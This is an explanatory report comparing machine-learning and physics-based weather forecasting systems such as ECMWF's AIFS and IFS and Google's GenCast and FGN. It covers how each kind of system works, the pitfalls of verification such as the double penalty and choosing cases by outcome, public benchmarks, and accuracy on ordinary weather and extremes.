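# Machine-learning and physics-based weather forecasts compared: accuracy, cost and failure modes

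## How do physics-based and machine-learning forecasts work?

A computer weather forecast starts from a description of the current atmosphere and calculates what it will be like hours or days later. For over half a century, weather services have done this by solving the equations of atmospheric motion on a grid, a method called numerical weather prediction (NWP). Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, credit better observations, physics and computers with extending useful forecasts by roughly a day per decade. Since 2022, machine-learning models have competed with these physics-based models. They take the same kind of starting description, but instead of solving the equations of motion, they apply relationships that a neural network has learned from decades of past weather.

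The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body serving 35 states, runs both kinds of forecasting system side by side. The physics-based one is called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and the machine-learning one is called the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS).

### The physics-based forecast

Forecasts begin with measurements. ECMWF receives around 800 million a day and passes about 60 million to the IFS after quality control, according to Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues in *From space to forecast*. Most come from some 90 satellite instruments, and the rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. Forecast models can use few satellite readings directly, because satellites measure radiation at particular wavelengths and software has to infer the air's temperature and humidity from it. The measurements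 also have large gaps, since at any moment no instrument is measuring the wind at most heights over most of the ocean.

Data assimilation fills the gaps between observations by starting from a short forecast made a few hours earlier, which already has a value at every grid point, and correcting it with the new observations. The Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Observations are the basis of it all* gives the example of estimating the state of the atmosphere at 12 UTC by adjusting the six-hour forecast that started at 06 UTC using the 12 UTC measurements. The more accurate source gets more weight. Suppose the short forecast puts a town at 20 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 22 °C with a typical error of half a degree. The best estimate is 21.6 °C, closer to the thermometer reading.

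ECMWF's method, in use since 1997, is four-dimensional variational data assimilation (4D-Var), and it does the same sum for the whole globe at once. In simplified form it searches for the starting state x that makes this quantity as small as possible:

J(x) = (x − b)² / B + Σ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(x))² / Rᵢ

Here b is the short forecast and B the variance of its error; yᵢ is one observation and Rᵢ the variance of its error. To compute Hᵢ(x), the system runs the model from x to the time of that observation and works out what the instrument would have recorded. It then alters x a little, runs the short forecast again, compares it with the observations, and repeats. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on data assimilation explains that the corrections are consistent with the physics because the model is run from every candidate x. The result, called the analysis, is the best available estimate of the present state of the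 atmosphere and the starting point for every forecast.

The model then steps the analysis forward in time. It divides the atmosphere into cells, which in the IFS are about 9 km across and stacked in 137 levels. According to ECMWF's user guide, one group of equations relates pressure, density, temperature and height at any instant, and another describes how wind, surface pressure, temperature and water vapour change with time. The computer uses the values in and around each cell to calculate the values one short time step later, and repeats this many hundreds of times to reach day 10.

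A 9 km grid cell is too large to resolve a gust or the updraft of a single thundercloud, so the model uses parametrisations, formulas that estimate the average effect of small processes from the values the grid does have. ECMWF's *Atmospheric physics* describes schemes for radiation, convection, cloud, turbulence and the drag of hills. The deep convection scheme takes the energy available to rising air in the column and assumes that convection will use it up over a given time, rather than simulating the storm cloud itself. Much of what people look up in a forecast, including rain, cloud cover and the temperature two metres above the ground, comes from these approximations. A physics-based model therefore combines physics with a good deal of tuned estimation, and Messori and colleagues point out that parametrisations which work well in most conditions may do worse in extreme ones.

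A single run of the model gives one forecast, called a deterministic forecast. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, a small error in the analysis can grow into a large error a week later. Since 1992 ECMWF has therefore also run an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on ensemble forecasting gives the current number as 51. One is a control forecast from the best available analysis, and the other 50 have small changes to the starting state and the model. If 36 of the 51 predict heavy rain in a city, the forecast probability is about 70%. The ensemble is reliable if heavy rain follows on about 70% of such occasions.

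Most published comparisons call ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast HRES and its ensemble ENS. For years HRES had a 9 km grid and the ensemble members had an 18 km grid. The members now have the 9 km grid too, and the name HRES fell out of use in May 2026, according to ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide*. The same forecast is now called the ensemble control.

### The machine-learning forecast

*FourCastNet* (2022) was among the first machine-learning models to forecast the whole globe on a fine grid. According to *HealDA* (2026), Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat HRES on most variables and lead times in 2023. Later models, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast, extended the method to ensembles. ECMWF began running its own single-forecast model, AIFS Single, operationally in February 2025.

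*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how AIFS Single makes a forecast. The model takes two snapshots of the atmosphere six hours apart, such as 06 and 12 UTC, and predicts the state at 18 UTC. Each snapshot contains wind, temperature, humidity and the height of pressure surfaces at 13 levels, along with surface fields such as two-metre temperature. The model then uses the 12 and 18 UTC states to predict the state at midnight, and continues in six-hour steps. A ten-day forecast takes 40 passes and a fifteen-day forecast takes 60. In each pass, one part of the network condenses the input onto a coarser mesh of 40,320 points, a second part transforms it through 16 layers, and a third spreads the result back over the full grid. A ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

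What the network does to its input depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training is the search for good values. The training program draws two successive states from an archive of past weather, has the network forecast the next one, measures the error against what the archive holds for that time, and shifts the adjustable numbers slightly so as to reduce it. AIFS Single went through 260,000 such steps, with 16 cases in each. Its error measure is a weighted mean of squared errors:

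L = mean of w × (forecast − archive)²

The average runs over all grid points, levels and variables. Developers choose the weights w. On pressure levels, for instance, the weights decrease with height, so an error at 500 hPa, about halfway up through the mass of the atmosphere, counts half as much as the same error at 1000 hPa. Squaring the errors matters more than the weighting. If a storm could be in either of two places, squaring penalizes a forecast of a strong storm in the wrong place more than a forecast of a weak one spread across both. This is one reason deterministic models produce smoother forecasts at longer lead times.

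The archive is nearly always ERA5, a reanalysis. ECMWF made it by running the data assimilation from one fixed version of the IFS, dating from 2016, on observations from every day since 1940. This produced gap-free hourly maps of the whole globe on a grid of about 31 km. ECMWF's archive of day-to-day analyses would be a less consistent training set, because the system that produces them changes roughly every year and the network would learn the effects of those changes as if they were changes in the weather. ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) states that most of the machine-learning models now available were trained on ERA5. AIFS Single was trained on the years 1979 to 2022.

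This long first stage is called pre-training. A much shorter second stage, fine-tuning, follows because a model in daily use starts from the latest operational analysis, which differs somewhat from ERA5. According to *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), the operational analysis has a grid of about 9 km, compared with 31 km for ERA5, and uses a version of the IFS that is a decade newer. For AIFS Single, ECMWF continued training for about 7,900 steps on its operational analyses from 2016 to 2022. During this stage the model was also trained to forecast from its own output, up to 72 hours ahead, a technique called rollout training. A good part of the model's skill comes from fine-tuning. In *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) built one version of the model with pre-training only and two with fine-tuning. The pre-trained version predicted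 the paths of tropical cyclones about as well as the IFS, and both fine-tuned versions did better.

This procedure does not guarantee physically possible output. The version of AIFS before 2025 regularly forecast negative rainfall, and in places it forecast more convective rain than total rain. Moldovan and colleagues fixed both faults by adding a final layer of simple functions. One turns negative values into zero. Another limits the network's forecast of the convective share to a fraction between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by the total rainfall. The change also improved the rain forecasts, possibly because the network could now represent dry conditions with any value below zero. Moldovan and colleagues did not try to enforce conservation of mass or energy, which is built into the equations of a physics-based model.

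Machine-learning ensembles need an error measure other than squared error, because minimising squared error does not train a network to produce a realistic spread. ECMWF trained AIFS ENS, the ensemble version of its AIFS model, with a measure based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which scores a group of forecasts together and penalises both distance from the outcome and the wrong spread. Each member needs one pass through the network per time step, whereas models such as GenCast need many because they build each state by gradually removing noise. ECMWF reports that Google DeepMind has since adopted the CRPS approach for its Functional Generative Networks. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the current version of AIFS ENS produces 51 forecasts out to 15 days, four times a day.

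### Dependence on physics-based systems

Machine-learning models of this kind rely on a physics-based system for both the reanalysis they trained on and the analysis they start from each day. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues write in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (2026) that the operational AIFS has a "hard dependency" on 4D-Var. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes an ensemble design whose members also start from physics-based output, using the slightly altered initial states that ECMWF prepares for its physics-based ensemble.

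An upgrade of the IFS in May 2026 showed how much the AIFS depends on the analyses it starts from. The new version, Cycle 50r1, treats snow on sea ice differently and couples the ocean more closely to the atmosphere, so its analyses differ near the surface. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that when ECMWF started the existing AIFS from the new analyses, errors in two-metre temperature rose by up to 20%, although the model itself had not changed. ECMWF had to train a new version, with only five months of trial data from the new system. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) tried a separate last stage of training on those months alone, which either overfitted or failed to adapt to the change. Mixing those months with the older analyses worked better and removed most of the degradation, but over Arctic sea ice the new version's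 temperature errors were still up to 30% larger than the old version's had been with the old analyses. Part of that increase arises because each version was compared with its own analysis, and the increase is smaller when both are compared with observations.

Training on ERA5 also limits machine-learning models, though the effects take longer to become apparent. ERA5 uses less than 5% of available observations, according to Boucher and colleagues, and its grid smooths out peaks. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, compares ERA5 with its successor, which has a 14 km grid, for Storm Egon, which crossed the English Channel in January 2017. The highest measured gust was 40.6 metres per second, compared with 38.7 in ERA6 and 32.7 in ERA5. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would therefore underestimate the peak gust by about a fifth. The first ERA6 data, for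 2007 onwards, are due towards the end of 2027.

Several groups are trying to forecast without the analysis, and some without reanalysis as well. Boucher and colleagues cite an estimate that better models could add one to two days of useful forecast, and better starting states four to five. Their system, GraphDOP, takes in twelve hours of raw observations and learns to predict the next twelve hours of observations, without using reanalysis at any stage. In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues tested it on June 2022. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, its upper-air forecasts were as accurate as those of the IFS for the first 24 to 36 hours and less accurate after that. It did better near the ground, where its two-metre temperature error started at 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for the IFS, and stayed lower until day 4. Its surface winds were more accurate than the IFS's out to day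 10.

Those numbers are striking for a system trained without any analyses, but they come from one summer month, with the IFS reduced to GraphDOP's coarser grid, and winter scores were worse. By April 2026 a prototype was running daily in near-real time. *OCELOT* (2026) attempts something similar for short-range forecasts. *FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines assimilation and forecasting in one network but keeps reanalysis among its training data, so it still depends on a physics-based model for training, though not for its starting conditions. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) still finds a significant gap between observation-driven models and the operational physics-based systems. For now, the machine-learning forecasts that weather services issue start from a physics-based analysis.

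### Tropical cyclones on a 28 km grid

Forecasters describe a tropical cyclone by its track, which is the path of its centre, and its intensity. They measure intensity either as the maximum sustained wind near the surface, in knots (1 knot is 1.85 km/h), or as the lowest pressure at the centre. Lower pressure tends to come with stronger wind, but storms with the same central pressure can have different maximum winds.

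A cyclone's track and intensity depend on very different scales. The cyclone drifts with the surrounding winds, in currents many hundreds of kilometres across, which even a coarse grid represents well. Its intensity depends on the core. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, gives a typical hurricane a radius of about 1,000 km but an eye only 15 to 30 km in radius, with the strongest winds in a ring around it. Moist air rises in that ring and releases the heat it has drawn from the ocean, which powers the storm, so a model has to represent the ring accurately to get the intensity right.

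Machine-learning models usually use a grid spacing of 0.25 degrees, or about 28 km, so a hurricane's eye is only one or two grid spacings wide. The band of violent wind beside it may fit inside a single cell, where one number represents nearly 800 square kilometres of air, some of it almost calm. The grid is still fine enough to show the storm as a whole. *FourCastNet* shows Hurricane Michael deepening on its way to Florida in 2018, whereas the 2-degree grid of earlier models is too coarse to show such a storm. But a 0.25-degree grid misses the peak winds. *Resolving Tropical Cyclone Intensity in Models* (2018) calculated that, even on optimistic assumptions, a grid this coarse should not produce a realistic number of category 4 and 5 hurricanes, those with winds of 113 knots or more. A model that did would have to misrepresent the shape of the wind field.

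ERA5's peak winds in intense cyclones are far too low. Its wind fields "mainly describe the broader circulation", according to *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026). *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) notes that the shortfall in wind is larger than the coarse grid alone would explain, and that central pressure is somewhat more accurate. Models trained to imitate ERA5 inherit its errors, and the same paper concludes that they cannot directly produce intensities that agree with the best track, the record that specialists compile from all observations after a storm.

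The modern analysis has a 9 km grid with about 6.6 million points per level, but it is interpolated to about 540,000 points before AIFS uses it, so much of the detail in a cyclone's core is lost before the first six-hour step. The IFS keeps the full grid, but even that has only three to six cells across an eye, and global physics-based models with grids of 10 to 25 km have also missed the highest cyclone winds. Hurricane forecasters therefore also use regional physics-based models, which follow a single storm with a grid of a couple of kilometres.

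## How can the two be compared fairly?

Two studies can test the same models on the same kind of weather and reach opposite conclusions. Messori and colleagues, who reviewed 73 papers on forecasts of extreme weather, attribute much of this disagreement to the choice of score, reference data and cases.

### Scores and skill

Bias is the average of forecast minus outcome, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. If one wind forecast is 10 knots too high and another is 10 knots too low, the bias is 0, but the mean absolute error and RMSE are both 10. If one forecast is perfect and the other is 20 knots too high, the bias and mean absolute error are both 10, but the RMSE is about 14.

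Bias and mean absolute error are most informative when reported together. *RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested machine-learning models on the weather of 2025. When Microsoft's Aurora started from ECMWF's operational analysis, its five-day forecasts of central pressure in tropical cyclones had a mean absolute error of 29.1 hPa and a bias of +29.1 hPa. The two figures can match only if practically every forecast had the pressure too high, and therefore the cyclone too weak.

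For ensembles, Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues (2026), in *TCBench*, use this form of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

CRPS = average distance of the members from the outcome − half the average distance between pairs of members

Suppose the observed wind is 50 knots. An ensemble whose three members all predict 40 has an average error of 10 and no spread, so its CRPS is 10. Members at 30, 40 and 50, which include the observed value, also have an average error of 10, but subtracting half the average distance between them, 6.7, gives a better score of 3.3. Needless spread worsens the score in the long run, because it increases the average error by more than the amount subtracted. A single forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error.

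None of these scores takes account of how hard the weather was to predict. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) therefore also reports skill, which Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define as

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

If the baseline misses a storm's position by 200 nautical miles and the forecast misses it by 60, the skill is 70%. Zero skill means the forecast is no better than the baseline, and a negative value means it is worse. For tracks, the NHC's baseline is CLIPER5, a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but no data on the surrounding atmosphere. Decay-SHIFOR5 is the equivalent baseline for intensity, and it accounts for storms weakening over land. In the 2025 Atlantic season, official intensity errors for forecasts 60 hours or more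 ahead were 40–50% above their five-year average. The baseline's errors were up to 90% above their own five-year average, so these storms were unusually difficult to forecast, and skill stayed near its record high.

Skill percentages from different papers may be measured against different baselines. TCBench's baselines are persistence, which assumes a storm's intensity and motion won't change, and the average change in past storms. Other papers use ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and 20% skill against that is much harder to achieve than 20% against persistence.

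### The double penalty

RMSE has a weakness that matters a great deal in this comparison. Suppose a gale of 50 units hits place A while place B stays calm.

| Forecast | At A | At B | Bias | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, but in the wrong place | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Blurred over both places | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Calm everywhere | 0 | 0 | −25 | 35 |

The sharp forecast is penalized twice, once for missing the gale at A and once for predicting a false one at B. The blurred forecast has half the RMSE but shows no gale anywhere. Even a forecast of no wind scores better than the sharp one, although only the sharp one would have warned anyone of a gale in the area. A forecast that predicts the right storm at the wrong hour is also penalized twice.

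Deterministic machine-learning models tend towards the blurred forecast, whereas HRES is closer to the sharp one. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that the two should not be compared directly. The machine-learning models estimate the average of the possible outcomes and HRES shows a single possible outcome, so a difference in score reflects the type of forecast as well as its quality. RMSE favours the average on ordinary days but favours HRES in a test restricted to extremes, because an average rarely reaches an extreme value. Their best evidence is that, on record-breaking heat, HRES had a much lower RMSE than the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, although both come from the same ECMWF model.

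Wessel and colleagues recommend comparing ensembles with ensembles. Where only single forecasts exist, *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons* (2025) applies the same statistical procedure to every model's forecasts, turning each one into a range of outcomes with probabilities, and then computes the CRPS. If a blurred forecast of 25 has preceded a gale half the time and calm the other half, the procedure can recover those odds. GraphCast still beat HRES by this measure, so smoothing alone did not explain its lead. The result for HRES was also very close to the CRPS of ECMWF's real ensemble, which is a good sign for the method. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adapts the method to extremes by giving them more weight.

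### Starting data and reference data

Early studies started machine-learning models from the ERA5 reanalysis and HRES, ECMWF's physics-based forecast, from the operational analysis. This gave the machine-learning models information that no forecaster would have had in time, because ERA5 combines observations over 12-hour windows and can include measurements made after the forecast's start. In 2024, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues instead started Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's physics-based forecast from the same conditions, according to *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026).

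Changing the starting data can change which model is more accurate. Li and colleagues measured the average position error of five-day tropical cyclone forecasts. Starting from ERA5 data, GraphCast was off by 320 km and Aurora by 428 km. Starting from operational data, GraphCast was off by 371 km and Aurora by 338 km. They attribute Aurora's improvement to fine-tuning on operational data, but some of the change may come from differences between model versions, because the benchmark lists separate versions for the two kinds of starting data.

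The choice of reference data, which are treated as the truth, matters at least as much. Google Research's *Headline scorecards* for the WeatherBench benchmark score operational models against ECMWF's analysis and all others against ERA5. Using data from each forecast's own family avoids penalising a model for differences between the two datasets, but the scores then measure distance from different targets. Using ERA5 for all models would favour those trained on it, while using the operational analysis for all may favour HRES.

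*MAUSAM* (2025), a study of the South Asian monsoon, shows that machine-learning forecasts tend to score best against the data used to train the models. All but one of the models had their lowest errors against ERA5. The exception, Aurora, was trained on a wider mix of data that included HRES, and its forecasts were closest to HRES. Errors were 15–45% larger when measured against 458 Indian weather stations than against ERA5.

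Weather stations are independent of both kinds of model, but they have limits. A thermometer in a valley measures the temperature there, while a model's grid cell covers hundreds of square kilometres. Li and colleagues compared ERA5 with more than 10,000 stations and found a typical temperature difference of 2.1 °C, so even a model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would show an error of that size against stations. AIFS's one-day temperature forecasts had an RMSE of 0.9 °C against the operational analysis and 2.3 °C against stations, and most of the second figure is probably due to the mismatch between points and grid cells. Such a large shared error makes good and bad models harder to tell apart. Stations are also dense in Europe and North America but almost absent at sea.

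Some rankings reverse when only the reference data change. Li and colleagues scored the same one-day forecasts of east–west wind against the operational analysis and against station observations. AIFS was clearly better than Aurora against the analysis, with an RMSE of 0.86 metres per second to Aurora's 0.98, but Aurora was slightly better against the stations, at 1.93 to 1.96. In the upper air, however, the leading models kept roughly the same order whether Li and colleagues used ERA5 or the operational analysis.

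Messori and colleagues cite two cases in which the comparison between machine-learning and physics-based models changed with the reference data. Dahl and colleagues (2026) found that machine-learning models that do well against ERA5 were no better than global physics-based models when their California winds were compared with station measurements, and were clearly worse than a high-resolution regional physics-based model. Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that which model was better at predicting cyclone intensity could depend on whether forecasts were compared with ERA5 or the best track. A model that reproduces ERA5's weak cyclones looks accurate against ERA5, but HRES did better than the machine-learning model FuXi against the best track.

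The best track is the obvious reference for checking cyclone forecasts, though specialists deliberately smooth this record of a storm's history. Cangialosi and colleagues note that it can place a hurricane 5–10 miles from the eye's precisely known position if that position did not represent the storm's general path. Weather agencies also define intensity differently. The US standard is the highest one-minute average wind, and Gomez and colleagues divide the winds of some machine-learning models by 0.88 to convert them to that standard.

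### Grid points and whole features

Most scores compare a forecast with the reference one grid point at a time, but people who use forecasts often care about a whole feature, such as an atmospheric river. This is a long, narrow band of air that carries large amounts of water vapour and can cause floods where it reaches land. Detection programs look for large enough areas where the transport of water vapour exceeds a threshold. One program requires 400 kilograms per metre per second across at least 500 grid points. If the true value along a river is 450 and a smooth forecast has 390, the forecast is only 13% too low at each grid point, but the program finds no river.

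Messori and colleagues describe three studies in which this contrast appeared. Lopez-Marti and colleagues (2025) found that machine-learning models matched or beat HRES on RMSE for vapour transport, but HRES was clearly better at detecting atmospheric rivers, especially in the middle latitudes and at short lead times. Davis and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with five machine-learning models along the US West Coast and found that HRES detected rivers better for the first four days. Aurora had a good RMSE but the worst detection. Swenson and colleagues (2026) found that machine-learning models placed the rivers well but made them too small, too weak and too smooth.

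McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Weather Bench*, got a different result. They measured how well the forecast atmospheric river overlapped the one in ERA5, and machine-learning models beat HRES in almost all cases. The models also placed rivers more accurately at landfall in North America, but not in Europe or Australia. Each set of results may be biased. McGovern and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, which may favour models trained on it. Many detection programs were designed for physics-based output, which Messori and colleagues warn may favour HRES. It is therefore still uncertain how much detection suffers in machine-learning forecasts. The finding that these forecasts make rivers too weak and smooth is easier to accept, because training on squared error is expected to do that.

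### Choosing cases by their outcome

Testing heat-wave forecasts only on days when heat waves occurred favors forecasters who exaggerate. Suppose there are 10 such days in 100. One forecaster predicts a heat wave every day and catches all 10. Another catches 8 and gives 4 false alarms. On the 10 heat-wave days the first forecaster scores better, although its forecasts are useless. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

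The critical success index (CSI) counts false alarms too:

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The first forecaster scores 0.10 and the second 0.57. The same problem appears with real models. In Li and colleagues' test of cold-surge forecasts made seven days ahead, Pangu-Weather correctly predicted 41% of events, more than any of the other six models. But about 91% of the cold surges it predicted did not happen, and its CSI was 0.075, compared with 0.234 for AIFS.

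Choosing cases by outcome can also mislead, even when nobody means to exaggerate. Wessel and colleagues found that on record-breaking hot days, HRES predicted higher temperatures than the mean of ECMWF's ensemble more than 80% of the time. Selecting only record days favours forecasts that happened to be on the hot side and leaves out times when a similarly hot forecast was wrong. They avoided this by setting a threshold for each place and month from the 1979–2017 climate and scoring every 2022 forecast against it, whether or not a record followed.

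McGovern and colleagues keep case studies but add unremarkable ones for comparison, such as regions where temperatures stayed within their normal range for at least five days. Machine-learning models had lower errors than HRES on those temperature cases. But on days with only minor thunderstorms, they generally predicted too much severe weather, a fault that testing only on outbreak days could have missed.

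### How the National Hurricane Center compares models

Some storms are much harder to predict than others, so a model's average error can fall if it produces no forecast for the hard ones. If a model makes 20 forecasts, 10 with errors of 100 km and 10 with errors of 300 km, its average error is 200 km. A second model that makes the same errors but loses track of the storm in five of the hard cases averages 167 km over the remaining 15. The NHC therefore compares models only on identical sets of forecasts, which it calls a homogeneous comparison. A model must also be available at least two-thirds of the time to be included. Google DeepMind's model was not available at the start of the 2025 season, so that year's comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

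Some forecasts also arrive too late for the NHC to use. It issues its 12 UTC forecast at 15 UTC, but the 12 UTC run of the GFS, the main US global physics-based model, is not ready until about 16 UTC. The NHC calls this a late model. Forecasters instead take the 06 UTC run and shift it to match the storm observed at 12 UTC. If that run predicted winds of 70 knots at 12 UTC and the storm actually has 80, the shifted forecast starts at 80. Forecasters shift the storm's position in the same way. The result is called an early model because it is available before the deadline. Its 48-hour forecast comes from the older run's 54-hour forecast. If the latest run is missing, the NHC can use one up to 12 hours old.

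This makes the test realistic, since it covers the guidance forecasters actually had. It also corrects the intensity at the start of the forecast, which particularly helps a model whose cyclones begin too weak. The NHC's intensity scores therefore can't be compared directly with scores for raw model output, such as those in RealBench.

### Two public benchmarks

Two recent benchmarks try to spare researchers from making all these choices afresh.

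| | TCBench | Extreme Weather Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Tropical cyclones worldwide, up to five days ahead | 115 severe thunderstorm cases, 98 tropical cyclones, 56 atmospheric rivers, 46 heat waves, 14 freezes |
| Test period | 2023 | 2020–2024 |
| Reference | IBTrACS, the global best-track archive | Weather stations, storm reports and IBTrACS; ERA5 for atmospheric rivers |
| Physics-based models | ECMWF's ensemble and the US global ensemble, GEFS | HRES |
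| Forecasts scored | Single forecasts and ensembles | Single forecasts |

TCBench tests how well models predict changes in the position and intensity of cyclones that already exist. If a model does not supply its own storm tracks, TCBench extracts them from the model's output, using the same tracking program for every such model. Earlier papers often used different trackers, which could change the results. TCBench counts an ensemble as predicting a storm if at least 30% of its members do.

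Unlike the NHC, TCBench does not require models to be compared on identical cases. Gomez and colleagues reason that with many models, such a rule would let the one that tracked the fewest storms determine the sample size. They publish each model's coverage alongside its errors. Only AIFS covered more than half of the possible cases, so the averages may describe quite different sets of storms. The models also started from different data, with Pangu-Weather and FourCastNetV2 using ERA5 and AIFS using the operational analysis. For both reasons, small differences in TCBench's rankings deserve little weight.

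Extreme Weather Bench uses scores suited to each hazard. For heat waves, it checks the highest daytime temperature and also the warmest night, because hot nights prevent people from cooling down. It allows the peak to arrive up to 24 hours early or late, which reduces the double penalty. For cyclones, it checks where and when the storm reaches land and how strong it is there. One weakness is that the test years overlap with the training data of some models, such as AIFS Single. McGovern and colleagues acknowledge this but consider a common set of cases worth the compromise.

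Neither benchmark includes a regional hurricane model, so a machine-learning model that scores best on cyclone intensity has beaten only global physics-based models. The test periods are also short, and Bröcker and colleagues urge caution about any conclusion from one year or a few, for physics-based models as well. Besides measuring errors in individual variables, a comparison should check whether forecasts reproduce the physical relationships between them, as *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) does with 820 events from 2022 to 2025.

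The paper on Extreme Weather Bench appeared in May 2026 and anyone can use the software, although Messori and colleagues still described the benchmark as unpublished that November. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, dates the first release to 27 January 2026 and version 1.0.2 to 30 April. Brightband's package page for *Extreme Weather Bench* now lists a minor update to that version, with 329 cases. The company also runs *Operational WeatherBench*, which ranks machine-learning and physics-based models daily on current forecasts. McGovern and colleagues plan to extend Extreme Weather Bench to ensembles and higher-resolution models.

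## Which is more accurate for ordinary weather and common extremes?

For ordinary weather, the best machine-learning models are now more accurate than the best physics-based model, ECMWF's IFS, on most variables and at most lead times. ECMWF runs both kinds of model, and its machine-learning forecasts typically have errors 5–15% smaller than its physics-based ones. For extremes, the advantage is smaller and varies with the place, the variable and the lead time. Physics-based models still do better on the strongest winds in a storm.

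### The headline results

Two results established the reputation of machine-learning forecasts, and Messori and colleagues cite both. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 targets, and in 2025 DeepMind's ensemble model, GenCast, beat ENS on 97.2% of 1,320. A target is one combination of variable, height and lead time, such as temperature at 850 hPa five days ahead. These percentages don't show how large the improvements were, because a 1% improvement counts as much as a 20% one. The targets also amount to far fewer independent tests than their number suggests, because a model that is better at 500 hPa on day 5 will nearly always be better there twelve hours later.

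GenCast's original test scored GenCast against ERA5 but ENS against the operational analysis. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison for all of 2023 with a version of GenCast fine-tuned on operational data. GenCast kept its lead over ENS when both were scored against the operational analysis.

Alet and colleagues mainly studied GenCast's successor, the Functional Generative Network (FGN). It consists of four separately trained networks that each produce 14 forecasts, for an ensemble of 56. At every six-hour step, each forecast receives a new set of 32 random numbers, which alter the network's calculations over the whole globe. The members therefore differ in coherent ways, rather than by unrelated noise at each grid point. The team chose the design using 2022 data and tested it on 2023 data. FGN had a better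 CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average and 18% at most. These figures exclude rain because the team had too little confidence in the reference data. Some of FGN's humidity fields also show a faint honeycomb pattern left by the network's internal mesh.

Google offers FGN's forecasts as WeatherNext 2. According to Google's *WeatherNext evaluations*, it is around 10–20% better than the operational GenCast, compared with an average of 6.5% in the FGN paper.

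Google introduced WeatherNext 3 on 3 September 2026. *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) describes a system that learns from weather stations and satellites as well as from analyses. It makes a new forecast every hour and maps temperature and moisture on a 5 km grid, compared with 25 km for its predecessor. The reported gains in rain forecasts, measured by CRPS, are up to 60% against a NASA satellite product, 30% against radar and 10% against rain gauges at early lead times. The 60% figure probably overstates the gain, because Google also trained the model on the satellite product. The 10% figure may understate it, because a gauge measures rain at a single point while a grid cell covers an area. Google cites Brightband's live rankings to support its claim that the model is the most accurate global one. A disclaimer in the accompanying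 paper, *WeatherNext 3* (2026), still labels the forecasts experimental.

### ECMWF's two systems side by side

The AIFS and the IFS make a cleaner comparison, because both start from the same analysis and the same team evaluates them. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS Single and AIFS ENS beat their physics-based counterparts on most upper-air and surface variables. The AIFS also makes fewer large temperature errors, especially in calm, settled winter weather. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, which makes them as accurate as IFS forecasts issued half a day to a day later.

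*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that machine-learning models lead the IFS by about a third of a day in forecasting the large-scale flow. A machine-learning forecast for noon on the fifth day is therefore about as accurate as an IFS forecast for 4 a.m. that day. The IFS leads the physics-based models of other weather centres by a similar amount.

The machine-learning models' lead tends to shrink unless developers retrain them on recent analyses. By 2025 the IFS had slightly overtaken Pangu-Weather in the upper air. Physics-based models also keep improving. An upgrade in November 2024 improved the IFS ensemble's CRPS for northern winter temperature by 11% at day 1 and 2% at day 10, and for wind by 12% and 6%. Gains of that size are comparable to the machine-learning models' whole lead, so results from 2023 compare those models with a weaker IFS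 than today's.

Averages over many variables also hide some losses. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) compared the two ensembles from March 2024 through February 2025.

| Variable | More accurate ensemble |
|---|---|
| Most upper-air variables | AIFS ENS, by up to 25% |
| Temperature at 100 hPa, in or near the stratosphere | IFS ENS |
| Two-metre temperature at weather stations | AIFS ENS at all lead times |
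| 24-hour rainfall at weather stations | AIFS ENS in the first half of the 15 days |
| Ten-metre wind at weather stations | IFS ENS |

AIFS ENS also had faults that barely affected its scores. It produced traces of rain or snow in deserts, blocky cloud fields and, after the first week, occasional false cold spells in places such as the Red Sea.

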